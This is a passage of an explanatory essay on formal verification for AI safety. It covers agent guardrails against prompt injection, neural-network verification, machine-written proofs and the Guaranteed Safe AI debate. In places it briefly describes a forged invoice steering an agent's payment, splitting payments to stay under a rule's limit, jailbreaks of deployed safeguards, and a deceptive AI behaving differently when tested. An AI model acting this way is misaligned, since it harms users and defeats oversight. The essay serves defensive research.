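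*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to teams of agents. If one agent queries a database and passes the result to another, instructions hidden in the result could reach both agents. Each agent receives the content as a tool's output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted at both stages. According to the paper, the loss of useful work should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

### Who writes the rules

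Other systems control an agent's commands without tracking its data. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition, and a response. For example, when an agent starts a payment and the amount is above a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. *Progent* (2025) restricts an agent to the tool calls that its current task needs.

In both cases a program enforces the rule, so the check is exact for every command that reaches it. But the guarantee covers only what the rule specifies. If the limit is $1,000 per payment, an agent can make two payments of $600 without asking anyone. AgentSpec also allows rules that respond by having the agent re-examine its own behaviour, and these depend on a model's judgement again.

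Progent goes further by letting a language model write the rules from the user's request and decide, after a tool call, whether the result calls for changing them. This helps when a task can't be specified in advance. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in today's email. The payee is unknown until the agent opens the email, so the model has to update the rules afterwards. If the invoice is forged, the update may permit a payment to the attacker, and the program would then allow that payment even though it enforces the rules correctly.

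An operator could allow such updates only to tighten the rules, so that anything the first set forbade would stay forbidden, whatever the agent read later. This would be safe for the same reason that a CEGAR refinement is, but the agent could no longer pay the invoice.

| System | What a program enforces | What a person or model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Data doesn't flow directly where the policy forbids | The labels on incoming data, and the policy |
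| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't rewrite the plan, and tool calls obey the policy | The plan, the labels and the policy |
| AgentSpec | The response follows whenever the event and condition occur | The rule |
| Progent with model-written rules | The agent makes no call outside the current rules | The model's view of what the task requires |

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists reliance on fixed policies among FIDES's limitations and tradeoffs. But a fixed policy does not change in response to an attacker's text, so an operator can review it once and test it on past cases.

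### CEGAR inside a neural network

Checks on data and commands treat the language model as a black box. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz applied CEGAR to neural networks themselves in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). Their method proves that a network's output never exceeds a limit for any input in a given range. It merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is always at least as high as the original's, so if the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too.

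A tiny network shows how merging works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − 2b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂.

To merge the neurons, the tool takes the larger of the two weights on each input. For a, the weights are 1 and −1, so it keeps 1. For b, they are −2 and 1, so it also keeps 1. The merged neuron is max(0, a + b). It replaces both neurons, so the tool adds up their outgoing weights, and the new output is 2(a + b). The inputs can't be negative, so larger weights can never lower a neuron's value. The merged neuron is therefore at least as large as either original, and twice its value is at least as large as their sum.

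If the limit is 4, the merged network passes, because its highest output is 4. If the limit is 3, it fails at a = 1, b = 1. The tool then runs the original network on the same input and gets 0, so the failure is a false alarm and the tool has to split the merged neuron again.

In a larger network, splitting only some of the merged neurons may be enough to remove a false alarm. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network outputs −6 for a certain input. The output rises to 6 after the tool merges two pairs of neurons, and falls to 1 in a partly refined version. If the limit were 5, the merged network would raise a false alarm on this input and the partly refined one would not.

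Taking the larger weight works only for neurons that push the output up. For neurons that push it down, the tool has to take the smaller one. Many neurons do both, through different connections, so the method starts by splitting each hidden neuron into four, as *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains. The four differ in whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and in whether raising the neuron raises or lowers the final output. The tool then merges only neurons of the same kind.

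Unlike in an AI monitor, the first check here takes more computation than the follow-up. The search for a counterexample in the merged network has to cover every input in the range, while replaying an alarm takes one quick run of the original network.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz show that any grouping of neurons of the same kind gives an over-approximation, so a finer grouping does too. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds neuron deletion, but warns that undoing merges and deletions without restriction can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) has the tool that merges neurons also produce a proof that the smaller network over-approximates the original. A separate program can check the proof, so users needn't trust the tool.

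These methods are far from covering a frontier language model. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. The language model Gemma 3 27B has about two million times as many weights. Language models also use attention, which multiplies activations together, so raising a neuron's value may increase the output for one input and decrease it for another. The four kinds of neuron don't allow for this.

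Specifying what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size. Engineers can state a requirement for an aircraft controller as a limit on a number, but nobody knows how to write "the answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon" as a limit on a language model's outputs. A developer could use such a method to certify that small changes to the input won't change a small classifier's answer, but that answer might still be wrong.

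### Proofs that a model writes

Progress on ordinary code has been much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

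The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running code on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover 239 of its test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could complete the proof.

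These proofs are too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts the length at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. No one has to read them, though, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

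This gives an AI monitor an exact second check for some alarms about code. Suppose a first check flags an agent's program because it might corrupt memory. The operator could require a proof that it cannot before running the program, and the agent could write the proof itself. An agent trying to deceive the operator would gain nothing by writing an invalid proof. If no proof arrives in time, the alarm stays unresolved.

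The guarantee covers only the stated property, though. An image decompression library could return a blank picture every time and still satisfy "never crashes". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of Anthropic's software into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. As proofs get easier to produce, they write, choosing the model and specification becomes the difficult part.

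The model of the computer also matters. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux, whereas most servers and PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects examine the compiled program instead of its source code, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the result.

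### How far the method can reach

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems as a whole. Developers of dangerous systems would supply a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Where feasible, the world model should over-approximate the system's possible effects, as a CEGAR abstraction does.

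The best argument for proving that a first check never misses is that a proof can cover every input, which avoids two weaknesses of testing. Tests can overlook failures, as when OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

Critics reply that nobody can supply the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and no software could collect enough. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does, so a specification that depends on its effects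 would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and give three answers. The first is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, a proof about 100 steps holds with a probability of at least 99%. For 10,000 steps, this lower bound falls to 37%, so an agent that works for long periods would need an extremely accurate model. It is also unclear how anyone would establish ε for events that have never happened.

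For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. This avoids having to predict people, but it is another over-approximation and would produce false alarms. If the recipient of an email might do anything, a verifier could hardly approve an assistant that sends email.

Their second answer is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument has a gap, because a plan has to work in only one way and the system can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong.

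The third answer is stronger. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least requires writing them down. People can then criticize the assumptions, and monitors can watch for situations where they fail. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. The traffic-light engineer who never saw an ambulance could have written a flawless proof about a model that didn't match the real light.

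Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, and the advocates concede much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on very many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may fail once a capable system starts optimizing against it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that other approaches to safety also require people to define what they want, and that AI could help people write and criticize specifications.

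The proofs of October 2026 support one of the advocates' predictions. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of expert work, and suggested that AI could take over much of it. AI has now done so for some properties of some libraries. The proofs don't resolve the critics' main objections, which concern the specification and the world model, because Anthropic had a clear property to prove, "never crashes", and a processor whose behaviour engineers can define.

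Both sides see some value in narrower goals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but doesn't think it can replace safety work on general-purpose AI, because developers who built only verified tools would fall behind competitors who didn't.

Advocates also suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the rule is that the machine must never print a sequence on a given list, a program can compare each order with the list, and a proof can cover every possible order. Proving that the machine will never print anything that could cause an epidemic would first require knowing which sequences could, and biologists don't. An attacker could order a dangerous variant that isn't on the list, and the machine would print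 it without breaking the rule it was proved to follow.
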